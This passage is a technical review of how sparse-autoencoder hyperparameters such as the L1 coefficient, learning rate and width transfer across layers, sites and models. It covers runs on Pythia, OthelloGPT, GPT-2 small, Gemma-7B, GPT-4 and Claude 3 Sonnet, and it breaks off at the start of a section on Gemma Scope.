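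The problem was more obvious at the MLP, where many latents never activated. The interpretability tests there used a lower coefficient, 0.00032, and only as many latents as activation entries. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, so the active latents no longer outnumbered the neurons. In the early layers, however, a large share of latents were active.

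One design choice also failed to carry over from the residual stream to the MLP. The residual-stream SAEs had tied weights, so the encoder and decoder shared one matrix. This halved the memory needed without hurting performance on the residual stream, but it did some harm on MLP data, where separate matrices kept more latents alive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their methods were "best suited to the residual stream". Their MLP runs tested whether the training procedure works at another site, and in the middle and later layers it largely didn't. They did not test whether one value of α suited all the residual-stream layers.

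### A narrow range in OthelloGPT

In early 2024, one of Cunningham's co-authors applied the same SAE design to OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. As with Pythia-70M, the vectors had 512 entries, the SAE had tied weights and twice as many latents as entries, and the learning rate was 0.001. But the sweep at layer 6 led to α = 0.077, about 90 times the value for Pythia.

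The two numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the Othello experiment chose α to minimise the unexplained variance plus a measure of how many latents were active, and the two projects' code may compute the error differently. Still, a copied α would have been a poor guess, because the usable range was narrow. Outside it, training collapsed until either no latents were active or the SAE explained none of the variance. These outcomes nearly coincide in this design because the decoder has no bias, so an SAE without active latents outputs zero. The chosen SAE had about 122 latents active on each move and almost no dead latents, and it left 17% of the variance unexplained.

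Some of the sensitivity may come from short training. The sweep made a single pass over the data, and a reader who had run similar experiments thought the SAEs were substantially undertrained and recommended 10 or even 100 times as much data. Another group's results were also less sensitive to the settings. It trained SAEs with various widths and L1 coefficients at layer 6 of an earlier OthelloGPT and reported that, across those settings, they recovered few of the board features that supervised methods can find, much as in the original experiment.

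The layer and the design mattered more for this result. After the experimenter tried earlier layers and untied the weights, the number of board features that latents could identify accurately rose from 9 to 33 out of 180.

### One coefficient for every layer of GPT-2 small

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence on how well settings carry over between layers. Bloom trained 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each on 300 million tokens. The description accompanying the download, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists a single L1 coefficient of 0.00008 and a single learning rate of 0.0004. Bloom read the residual stream as it enters each layer, so the activations at layer 0 are only the embeddings, the model's first vector representations of its input. Without an SAE, the model's prediction loss is 3.3.

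| Layer | L0 | Sum of latent activations | Variance explained | Latents alive | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 41.0 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 51.9 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 75.0 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 90.2 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 108.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 136.1 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
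| 7 | 57.3 | 138.1 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 167.4 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 198.4 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 215.1 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 270.1 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

Training worked at every layer, and at least 80% of the latents stayed alive at each one. But L0 rose almost sixfold from layer 0 to layer 9. Keeping L0 at about 40 throughout would have required a smaller sparsity coefficient in the first layers and a larger one in the later layers.

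The likely reason, which Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom, is that norms are larger in later layers, so a fixed L1 coefficient encourages sparsity less strongly there. This is the $\lambda/c$ effect from the previous section, and it is consistent with the rise in L0 from layer 1 to layer 9.

But it doesn't fit the whole table. Between layers 0 and 1, the sum of latent activations grows ninefold while L0 rises by only a fifth. Between layers 9 and 10, the sum grows again but L0 falls by a quarter. Both comparisons suggest that the structure of the activations changes as well as their size, although the sum is only a rough guide to scale because a few tokens with huge norms can inflate an average.

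Unexplained variance also rises, from 1.6% at layer 1 to 8.0% at layer 9, even though almost five times as many latents are active. A weaker penalty alone should have reduced it, so the later layers are harder to reconstruct from a few latents. Retuning $\lambda$ to equalise L0 would have widened the reconstruction gap.

The dead latents were in the early layers, the reverse of what Cunningham and colleagues found at the MLP. A stronger effective penalty in the early layers would explain this, since Bloom notes that reducing the penalty kills fewer latents. Bloom at first credited the low numbers of dead latents to ghost gradients, a form of the auxiliary loss described earlier. The ghost gradient code turned out to have a bug, and after further tests Bloom attributed the low numbers in later layers to halving the width from about 50,000.

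One reader independently evaluated layers 1 and 7 and reproduced Bloom's L0 and sum of activations, but got a much higher prediction loss with the SAEs in place. Another, Logan Riggs, reportedly got results closer to Bloom's, and the two readers may disagree because they handled padding and tokenisation differently. The trend in L0 is better supported than the losses.

Bloom did not set out to test transfer, and the table has only one run per layer, so we can't tell from it whether another learning rate or coefficient would have given a better SAE at the same L0. For other models, or other parts of the same model, Bloom advised keeping the architecture, except perhaps the width, but said the learning rate, the L1 coefficient and the number of tokens would "all likely need to be tuned in practice".

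## Google DeepMind's sweeps on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B

Bloom's table has one run per layer, all at the same learning rate. An appendix to Google DeepMind's Gated SAE paper (April 2024) lists λ, the learning rate, L0 and the share of live latents for each run. For Gemma-7B alone, it covers 88 ordinary ReLU SAEs. Many of these differ only in layer or site, and some differ only in learning rate.

### How the runs were set up

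Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to compare ordinary ReLU SAEs, which they call baselines, with a new design that avoids shrinkage. The encoder of a Gated SAE has one part that decides which latents are active and another that sets how strongly. The two parts share their directions, but each has its own biases and scales. With $\pi(x)$ for the values that the first part computes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi(x))\|_1 + \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|_2^2.$$

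The L1 penalty acts only on the first part, so it doesn't reduce the strength of active latents. Because an on-or-off decision has no useful gradient, the last term trains the first part by using its values to reconstruct the vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty is still L1, so a Gated SAE is as sensitive to changes in activation scale as an ordinary ReLU SAE.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the learning rate for the baseline on gelu-1l, the one-layer model Nanda had used, and arrived at 0.0003. They used this value for every Gated SAE on every model. For the baselines on the two larger models, they divided the squared error by the mean norm of the activations, "motivated by better hyperparameter transfer", and raised the learning rate to 0.001 on Pythia-2.8B and to 0.00075 or 0.001 on Gemma-7B. Adam largely cancels a change in the size of the loss, so the division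 alone doesn't explain the higher rates. The team noticed no difference in the best sparsity-fidelity curve and didn't sweep the learning rate further.

They trained on all three sites, at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. Each run used batches of 4,096 vectors, for a total of about 1.6 billion vectors on Pythia and 1.2 billion on Gemma. Most baselines had 196,608 latents and most Gated SAEs had 131,072, because they gave the baselines 50% more latents to equalise the compute. The appendix's description swaps the two widths, but its tables agree with the main text. They mostly followed Anthropic's procedure for resampling dead latents. After each resampling, they also cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back over 1,000 steps.

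### Equal settings at different layers

These are baselines on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, all with λ = 0.00003:

| Layer | L0 at rate 0.00075 | Latents alive | Delta loss | L0 at rate 0.001 | Latents alive | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.4 | 38.9% | 0.29 | 18.1 | 16.8% | 0.64 |
| 13 | 29.0 | 8.6% | 0.66 | 39.2 | 26.3% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 39.1 | 35.6% | 0.61 | 25.2 | 3.1% | 1.58 |

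The error is divided by the mean norm, so scale can't explain much of the difference in L0. L0 rises with depth at the lower rate but peaks at layer 13 at the higher rate, so no layer has the highest L0 at both.

The number of dead latents depends even more on the learning rate. Layer 13 has the fewest live latents at 0.00075 and the most at 0.001. Delta loss is also lower at 0.001, so someone comparing the two rates at layer 13 would choose 0.001. At layer 20, that choice would leave about 6,000 of the 196,608 latents alive and raise the delta loss 2.6-fold.

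The Gemma-7B tables contain 14 pairs of baselines that differ only in the learning rate. The higher rate left fewer latents alive in ten pairs and more in four. L0 changed most extremely at the MLP output of layer 13 with λ = 0.00008, where raising the learning rate from 0.00075 to 0.001 increased L0 from 1.4 to 11.3 and the share of live latents from 10% to 73%. On the residual stream of the same layer, with the same λ, the learning rate hardly mattered. L0 was 17.5 at one rate and 18.0 at the other, and at least 95% of the latents were alive at both.

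This sensitivity is compatible with the finding that the learning rate made no noticeable difference to the best curve. That curve runs through the best SAEs, so a failed run doesn't change it as long as a run with another λ does well at a similar L0. For example, at layer 20 with a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.00005 gave an L0 of 27.8, with 88% of latents alive and a delta loss of 0.49. Someone who runs a sweep would hardly notice the failure at λ = 0.00003, but someone who reuses a single value could end up with the failed SAE.

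Some of the differences must be noise, since nearly every row is a single run. Only one baseline setting on Gemma-7B appears twice, at the MLP output of layer 20 with λ = 0.00002. The two runs have L0s of 68 and 76, with 53% and 66% of latents alive. The changes at layer 20 of the residual stream are much larger than the differences between these two runs, but one repeated setting can't show how noisy the other sites are. In the conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain that error bars would have taken too much compute. One SAE took up to 47 hours to train.

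### Other sites and the other model

Each row below again shows baselines with the same settings. The Pythia residual-stream SAEs are narrower, with 49,152 latents. Their row uses λ = 0.00002 because it is the only value that appears at all five layers.

| Model and site | λ | Learning rate | Layers | L0 | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, MLP output | 0.00003 | 0.00075 | 6, 13, 20 | 15, 81, 57 | 15%, 73%, 97% |
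| Gemma-7B, attention output | 0.00003 | 0.00075 | 6, 13, 20 | 55, 69, 50 | 100%, 99%, 97% |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 12, 16, 28 | 78, 55, 37 | 100%, 100%, 93% |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 4, 12, 16, 20, 28 | 62, 75, 63, 52, 92 | 97%, 73%, 71%, 66%, 71% |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 4, 12, 16, 20, 28 | 28, 52, 43, 33, 21 | 97%, 67%, 68%, 47%, 20% |

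λ comes closest to transferring at attention outputs, where the same value gave an L0 between 50 and 92 across eight layers of two models. At Gemma's MLP outputs, L0 varied more than fivefold over three layers.

The attention rows also show that a difference in vector length doesn't explain the results. Gemma-7B's joined attention heads have 4,096 entries and its residual stream has 3,072. Because the trainers average the error over the entries, the effective penalty is a third stronger at the attention output. Other things being equal, L0 should be lower there than on the residual stream, but at λ = 0.00003 it is higher at all three layers.

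In Pythia's residual stream, the share of live latents falls from 97% at layer 4 to 20% at layer 28, but L0 nearly doubles between layers 4 and 12 before falling to its lowest value at layer 28. Layers 4 and 28 have a similar L0 (28 and 21), but their delta losses are 0.15 and 1.27.

### When a weaker penalty doesn't raise L0

The usual remedy for a wrong L0 is to adjust λ, on the assumption that a smaller λ lets more latents activate. At several sites this assumption failed. These baselines are at the MLP output of Gemma-7B's layer 6, with a learning rate of 0.00075:

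| λ | L0 | Latents alive | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.6 | 69.9% | 60% |
| 0.00007 | 12.0 | 95.0% | 75% |
| 0.00005 | 17.1 | 68.1% | 75% |
| 0.00003 | 15.3 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 0.000015 | 14.9 | 3.0% | 48% |

The penalty works as expected down to λ = 0.00005. Below that, L0 falls slightly even though the penalty on each latent is weaker, probably because so few latents are left to activate. The last SAE is worse than the second, with more active latents and a poorer reconstruction.

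Something similar happened on the residual stream of layer 20, where λ of 0.00004, 0.00002 and 0.000015 all gave an L0 between 46 and 51. The first SAE had 99.9% of its latents alive, while the other two had about 9% alive and about twice the delta loss. Searching for the λ that gives a chosen L0 can therefore lead to quite different SAEs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that resampling increased both L0 and loss recovered, which they say also makes sweeps difficult. The L0 of a finished run depends partly on how many latents resampling has revived, so a short trial run that stops before a resampling step can give a misleading estimate of it.

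Google DeepMind's first lesson from scaling up is that "Learned feature death is unpredictable", with few patterns in which runs had many dead latents. This seems right across sites, but some sites do show one. On the residual stream at layers 13 and 20, weaker sparsity penalties went with more dead latents, the opposite of what Bloom observed on GPT-2 small. Every baseline there with λ of 0.00007 or more kept over 92% of its latents alive, and every baseline with λ of 0.00003 or less kept under 36%. At layer 6, all nine baselines kept under 39% alive, but none had a λ above 0.00003, so a stronger penalty might have helped there too.

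The paper doesn't explain this pattern, and the counting method is unlikely to be the cause. In the conference version's plot of dead latents, a latent counts as alive if it activated in the last million tokens, so some "dead" latents may only activate rarely. But a weaker penalty should make rare latents activate more often, so more latents would be counted as alive at a low λ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also don't make clear how they chose the rows. They describe them in one place as runs on the best sparsity-fidelity curve, but say elsewhere that the tables include other runs as well. The rows for layer 6 of the MLP support the second description, since some are clearly off the curve. The tables may still leave out some failed runs. If so, training was less reliable than it appears from the tables.

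### The last layer of Gemma-7B

The baselines failed on the residual stream at layer 27, which appears to be the last of Gemma-7B's 28 layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list λ values from 0.000002 to 0.000012 for this layer, all far below those that worked best at layers 13 and 20. No run kept more than about 3% of its latents alive, and the best run raised the model's loss from 2.54 to 6.32. The table has no layer 27 runs with a larger λ, so it doesn't show whether the values that worked at layer 20 would have done better.

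The MLP output at this layer is also unusual. Zeroing it raises the loss to 26.1, compared with 2.69 at layer 20. Even zeroing the whole residual stream after layer 27 raises the loss less. The baselines here had fewer than 2% of their latents alive, yet one recovered 95% of the loss. Its delta loss was still 1.17, because loss recovered is measured relative to the very high loss from zeroing.

At the attention output, loss recovered is useless for choosing λ, because removing information improves the score. Several SAEs recovered more than 120% of the loss, which means the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the true activation. One of them had an L0 that rounds to zero, so it was replacing almost every activation with the same constant vector. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their text data, which was not identical to the data used to train Gemma. Replacing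 this attention output with its mean lowers the loss on their data.

### Width and shuffling on Pythia-2.8B

Width was one of two settings that had seemed safe on smaller models but needed changing on Pythia-2.8B. Early runs on its residual stream had so many dead latents that Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the width of most SAEs there to a quarter, from 196,608 to 49,152 for baselines and from 131,072 to 32,768 for Gated SAEs.

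A few of the wider runs remain in the tables. In a layer 16 baseline with 196,608 latents and an L0 of 49, only 1.1% of the latents were alive. That is about 2,100, fewer than the 2,560 entries in the activation vector. A baseline a quarter as wide, with an L0 of 56, had about 29,000 live latents and a delta loss of 0.39, compared with 1.54 for the wider SAE. The two runs also differ in λ (0.000008 and 0.000015), so width may not account for all of the gap in delta loss and live latents.

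The other change concerned shuffling. SAE trainers usually collect activations in a buffer and draw batches from it in random order, so that one batch doesn't come from a few related passages. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (December 2023), Conmy ranked five parts of the recipe from most to least important on gelu-1l: width, resampling, lowering and re-warming the learning rate, the learning rate itself, and shuffling, which was marked "not important?".

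Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that shuffling the buffer of a million activations was important on Pythia-2.8B, but they had also lengthened the text sequences from 128 tokens to 2,048. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 consecutive activations covers 32 texts if the sequences are 128 tokens long, but only two if they are 2,048 tokens long. The longer sequences alone could therefore explain why shuffling became important, and the paper has no run that separates their effect from that of the change of model.

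### Whether Gated SAEs were less sensitive

The Gated SAEs had far fewer dead latents on most of Gemma-7B. For the residual stream at layers 6, 13 and 20, the tables list 13 Gated SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 70, and all had at least 96.9% of their latents alive. Of the 27 baselines in the same L0 range, 17 had fewer than half alive.

At the last layer, the Gated design helped less. On the residual stream, about 30% of latents were alive and the lowest delta loss was 0.97, much better than the baselines but still poor. At the MLP output, no Gated SAE had more than 6.2% of its latents alive.

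On Pythia's residual stream, the Gated SAE's higher share of live latents is mostly an effect of width. At layer 20, 65% of latents were alive in a Gated SAE with an L0 of 39, compared with 47% in a baseline SAE with an L0 of 33. But the baseline was 1.5 times as wide and had slightly more live latents in total, about 22,900 compared with 21,300.

The learning rate may also have favoured the Gated SAEs. They were trained at 0.0003, less than half the lowest rate used for the Gemma baselines, and a higher rate left fewer latents alive in most of the matched pairs. Training the baselines at 0.0003 would have tested this, but the tables for the larger models don't include such a run.

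Rajamanoharan and colleagues didn't divide the Gated SAEs' error by the mean norm, so the same λ should have a weaker effect where activations are larger. The next table gives estimates of the λ needed for an L0 of 50 on Pythia's residual stream, interpolated between the narrower runs on logarithmic scales.

| Layer | λ for baselines (error divided by mean norm) | λ for Gated SAEs (error not divided) |
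|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000014 | 0.0010 |
| 12 | 0.000020 | 0.0021 |
| 16 | 0.000017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.000014 | 0.0033 |
| 28 | 0.000009 | 0.0047 |

The required λ rises steadily with depth for the Gated SAEs, almost fivefold in total, while for the baselines it varies by a factor of about two with no steady rise. This suggests that the division worked as intended for L0, even though it didn't prevent dead latents. If both designs need the same penalty relative to the activation scale, the ratio of the two columns should track the mean norm. That ratio grows about sevenfold from layer 4 to layer 28. The paper doesn't list the norms, so this is an inference.

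The Gated SAEs were also more predictable within a layer, at least under moderate penalties. On the residual stream of Gemma-7B's layer 20, three runs with λ = 0.0005 gave an L0 of 28.0, 28.5 and 29.3. L0 varied much more between runs under weak penalties. Two runs at layer 13 with λ = 0.0001 gave 97 and 146, and two at layer 6 with λ = 0.00002 gave 95 and 801. Some of these figures may be wrong, because four other rows with weak penalties list a negative L0, which is impossible. Even so, anyone who lowers λ to reach a high L0 shouldn't expect runs to be as consistent as they are at a lower L0.

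The Gated runs are also the paper's best evidence for reusing a learning rate. The rate of 0.0003 came from baseline SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer model, yet Gated SAEs trained with it at three other sites in Gemma-7B had few dead latents at most layers. It is unknown whether this rate was close to the best for them, because every Gated SAE in the tables uses it.

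## Scaling at one chosen layer: OpenAI on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet

Google DeepMind mostly kept the width of its SAEs fixed and varied the layer and site. Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI instead each chose one layer of a large commercial model and trained SAEs of increasing width on it, up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million on GPT-4. Full sweeps at that size would have taken too much compute, so both labs tuned smaller SAEs and extrapolated the trends.

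### OpenAI's layers and inputs

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through, and a layer five sixths of the way through each model in the GPT-4 series. They chose these layers because they wanted one that contained many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token, and because an early trial on the last layer of GPT-2 small had given worse results. Their scaling laws therefore describe layers where they had reason to expect SAEs to work well.

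Gao and colleagues subtracted from each activation vector the average of its own entries, then divided the result by its length, so that every input had norm 1. Unlike dividing a whole site by one constant, this also removes differences in length between tokens. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others, and Gao and colleagues think one of the main effects of the normalisation is to reduce that vector's weight. The subtraction takes the same number from every entry of a vector instead of subtracting the mean vector, so it doesn't remove an offset that all tokens share.

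K replaced λ and all inputs had norm 1, so the main settings left to predict were the learning rate, the width and the number of tokens.

### Extrapolating the learning rate

Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate at six widths between 2,048 and 65,536 latents. This sweep gave the rule from the first section, that the largest rate at which training converges falls with the square root of the width $M$:

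$$\eta_{\max}(M) = \eta_{\max}(M_0)\,\sqrt{M_0/M}.$$

Suppose the limit at 65,536 latents is 0.0008. An SAE with $2^{24}$ latents (about 16.8 million) is 256 times as wide, so its limit is 16 times lower, at 0.00005. Reusing 0.0008 for the wider SAE would far exceed that limit.

Over such a distance, a small error in the exponent matters. The limit at the larger width would be about 0.00009 if it fell as $M^{-0.4}$, and about 0.00003 if it fell as $M^{-0.6}$. Gao and colleagues also fitted separate power laws for the learning rate to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They warn that individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate.

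Gao and colleagues trained the largest GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to train it to convergence. At the end of training, 7% of its latents were dead. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The run shows that an extrapolated learning rate can give stable training at this width, but not that the rate was close to the best.

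Two other optimiser settings mattered at large scale. One was a small constant that Adam adds to a gradient's recent size before dividing by it. This constant normally has no effect, but in a very wide SAE each latent activates so rarely that its gradient, averaged over a batch, can be tiny. With K = 32 and $2^{24}$ latents, the average latent activates once in about 524,000 tokens, or roughly once in four of OpenAI's large batches. If the gradient's recent size is $10^{-8}$ and the constant is at its common default of $10^{-8}$, the step is only half the intended size. With the value that Gao and colleagues used in many experiments, $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, the step is 94% of the intended size. They lowered the constant further for some of the largest runs.

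The other setting was gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient. The GPT-2 small runs did without it, but the GPT-4 SAEs needed it to stay stable at higher learning rates.

The earlier argument about biases implies that the learning rate of the decoder bias should grow in proportion to the activations, but Gao and colleagues found that they could set it to "an extremely wide range of values" with little effect on quality. However, they started this bias at the geometric median of the data, so it had less far to move, and a TopK SAE has no thresholds to learn. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE whose biases start at zero could be more sensitive to their learning rate.

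### When the language model grows

For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for the error as a function of both width and K. At K = 32 it reduces to

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,M^{-0.163}.$$

This gives an FVU of about 0.45 at 65,536 latents and 0.30 at $2^{24}$. The 0.20 is error that would remain at this K at any width. Gao and colleagues did not expect this remaining error, and suggest that part of each activation may be unstructured noise.

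The formula's coefficients are specific to GPT-4. When OpenAI compared language models of different sizes at K = 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same FVU, and their error fell more slowly as the SAE grew. A width adequate for a small model may therefore be too small for a large one, and a wider SAE needs a lower learning rate.

The number of tokens to convergence appears to scale similarly with width $M$ in both models. It grew as $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, so a 256-fold increase in width requires about 37 times as many tokens on GPT-4 and 28 times as many on GPT-2 small.

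It is less clear whether the best learning rate depends on the language model when the SAE's width stays the same. The square-root rule doesn't include $n$, the number of entries in the activation vector. But the entries of a unit-norm encoder row are typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if $n$ is four times as large, the same Adam step changes each entry by twice as large a fraction. This suggests that larger models need lower rates. Gao and colleagues don't report taking a rate tuned on one model and testing it on another at the same SAE width.

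FVU may also be a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that on middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the variance explained can rise with model size even as the reconstruction harms the model's predictions more. The post attributes this to changes in activation variance and stresses that its results are not a scaling law. Gao and colleagues instead saw FVU rise with model size, possibly because they scaled every vector to the same length.

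### Other layers and sites of GPT-2 small

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report sweeping the learning rate in GPT-2 small at the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each block. The best rate varied by less than a factor of two. This is better than one would expect from Gemma-7B, where raising the rate by only a third sometimes killed most of the latents. OpenAI's SAEs had normalised inputs, a fixed K and an auxiliary loss for dead latents, any of which could have made them less sensitive to the learning rate. The sweep covered only one small model, so it doesn't show whether the range would be as narrow in GPT-4.

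The number of training tokens transferred less well between layers. Earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so training at layer 2 could stop too soon if it used the number of tokens chosen at layer 8.

Reconstruction quality also varied by layer and site. In the residual stream, FVU was lowest at early layers and rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. Delta loss, however, kept getting worse through those two layers, so comparing layers by FVU alone would make SAEs look better where their reconstructions harm the model's predictions most. At the attention and MLP outputs, FVU peaked around layer 6.

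### Anthropic's default recipe

"Update on how we train SAEs", in Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, gives default settings for inputs scaled to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. The defaults are λ = 5, a learning rate of 0.00005 and 200,000 steps in batches of 2,048 or 4,096. λ rises from zero over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. The L1 penalty multiplies each latent activation by the length of its decoder column, so the columns no longer need to be held at length 1. Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling.

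Anthropic reported that, with this recipe, wider SAEs consistently reached a lower loss, up to a few million latents, for transformers of various sizes and for both MLP activations and the residual stream. But λ = 5 did not give the same L0 everywhere in its results, and Anthropic did not claim that it would. All the SAEs below have 131,072 latents and the same training length.

| Model and site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | FVU at λ = 5 |
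|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP activations | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 0.07 |
| Four-layer model, MLP activations (layer 2) | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 | 0.13 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream (layer 2) | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 0.16 |

The highest L0 is about twice the lowest at λ = 5 and about three times the lowest at the other two values of λ. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 divides L0 by 1.9 in the first row and by 3.8 in the last, so a correction that works at one site would overshoot or undershoot at another.

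Part of the gap between the two sites of the four-layer model may come from the choice of norm. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If that is true here, the same λ is half as strong at the MLP as on the residual stream when both are converted to norm 1, so the MLP's λ of 5 corresponds to 2.5 on the residual stream. Interpolating between the residual-stream runs gives an L0 of about 66 at λ = 2.5, close to the MLP's 69.9. A norm of 1 would probably have made λ transfer better between these two sites, though scaling to $\sqrt{n}$ may suit comparisons between models.

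L0 can also change when the site and λ stay the same. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Anthropic therefore advises care when comparing runs by L0.

### Extrapolating to Claude 3 Sonnet

A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained only on the residual stream at the middle layer. Residual stream vectors have fewer dimensions than those of the MLP, which saves compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

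Anthropic kept λ = 5 and used the training loss, the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, to choose other settings. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times the number of training steps. With the learning rate fixed, they varied both and found the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. As compute increased, the best width and number of steps both grew approximately as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster.

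They then swept the learning rate at several of these best combinations. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute, and they extrapolated that trend to the larger runs. For the final SAEs, they also tried a narrow range of rates around the prediction and kept the one with the lowest loss, which gives some protection against a poor extrapolation.

Anthropic's paper doesn't give the exponent for the learning rate. If width and steps each grow as the square root of compute, OpenAI's limit on the learning rate falls as the inverse fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times as much compute lowers it tenfold. Anthropic's best learning rate would follow the same trend only if it stayed a constant fraction of that limit.

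Fixing the learning rate in the first sweep may have biased the later choices. A rate that suits narrow SAEs could be too high for wide ones, which would make extra latents look less useful than they are. In its April scaling study, Anthropic acknowledged that tuning the learning rate together with width and steps might change the trends.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with the following shares of dead latents:

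| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

All three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. But the low share of dead latents from April did not carry over to the wider SAEs. More than a third of the latents were dead even in the SAE with 4 million, by the same cut-off of 10 million tokens. The widest SAE had eight times as many latents as the next widest, but only about four times as many live ones.

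Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE were dead, so a high share isn't inevitable at this scale. Gao and colleagues attribute their low numbers mostly to the auxiliary loss and to starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder column. Anthropic also initialized its encoder this way, so the auxiliary loss may explain much of the difference, though the language models, activation functions and training lengths also differed.

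λ = 5 itself did not come from an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues had found that a low loss at this value tended to go with interpretable latents, but they had "little confidence" that the loss was the best measure. Their scaling analysis predicts how to spend compute once someone has settled on λ, and it covers one layer of one model. Anthropic's earlier scaling study had likewise used one site, the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. It warned that the details were likely to vary with the model and the layer, and suggested that other groups conduct similar analyses.

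### Other ways to choose the rate

Maximal update parametrisation, a method from language-model training, is a more theoretical way to reuse learning rates. It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the network's width, so that a training step changes the activations by a similar amount at any width. A learning rate tuned on a narrow network should then be close to the best one for a wide network.

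The method doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because its usual derivation assumes that every hidden unit contributes to the output. With Adam, it would lower the decoder's learning rate in proportion to $M$, or 256-fold in the example above, compared with 16-fold under OpenAI's rule. In a TopK SAE, only K latents contribute however large $M$ is, so changes in the output needn't grow with $M$ as the derivation assumes. Learning rates for SAEs would need a new derivation that accounts for both sparsity and the length of the activation vector.

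Both laboratories judged learning rates mainly by training loss or reconstruction error. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, shows that these measures can mislead. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the SAE's reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but the directions learned by TopK SAEs with different random seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. A learning rate or training length chosen by when the loss flattens could therefore produce an SAE whose latents still depend heavily on the random seed.

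## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: one recipe for every layer

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose a layer where they expected SAEs to work well. For *Gemma Scope*, released in August 2024, Google DeepMind needed settings that worked at every layer and site of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00007, and one bandwidth, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, in every run. They varied the number of training tokens only with the SAE's width, and swept only λ separately for each layer, site and width.

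The two models have 26 and 42 layers with three sites each, or 204 places. Each place has SAEs of two widths, which makes 408 combinations, and most combinations have about five SAEs with different values of λ. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 with all the sparsity levels. They also trained SAEs with up to a million latents at a few residual-stream layers, and SAEs with 131,072 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 27B. The project took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

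### Where the fixed settings came from

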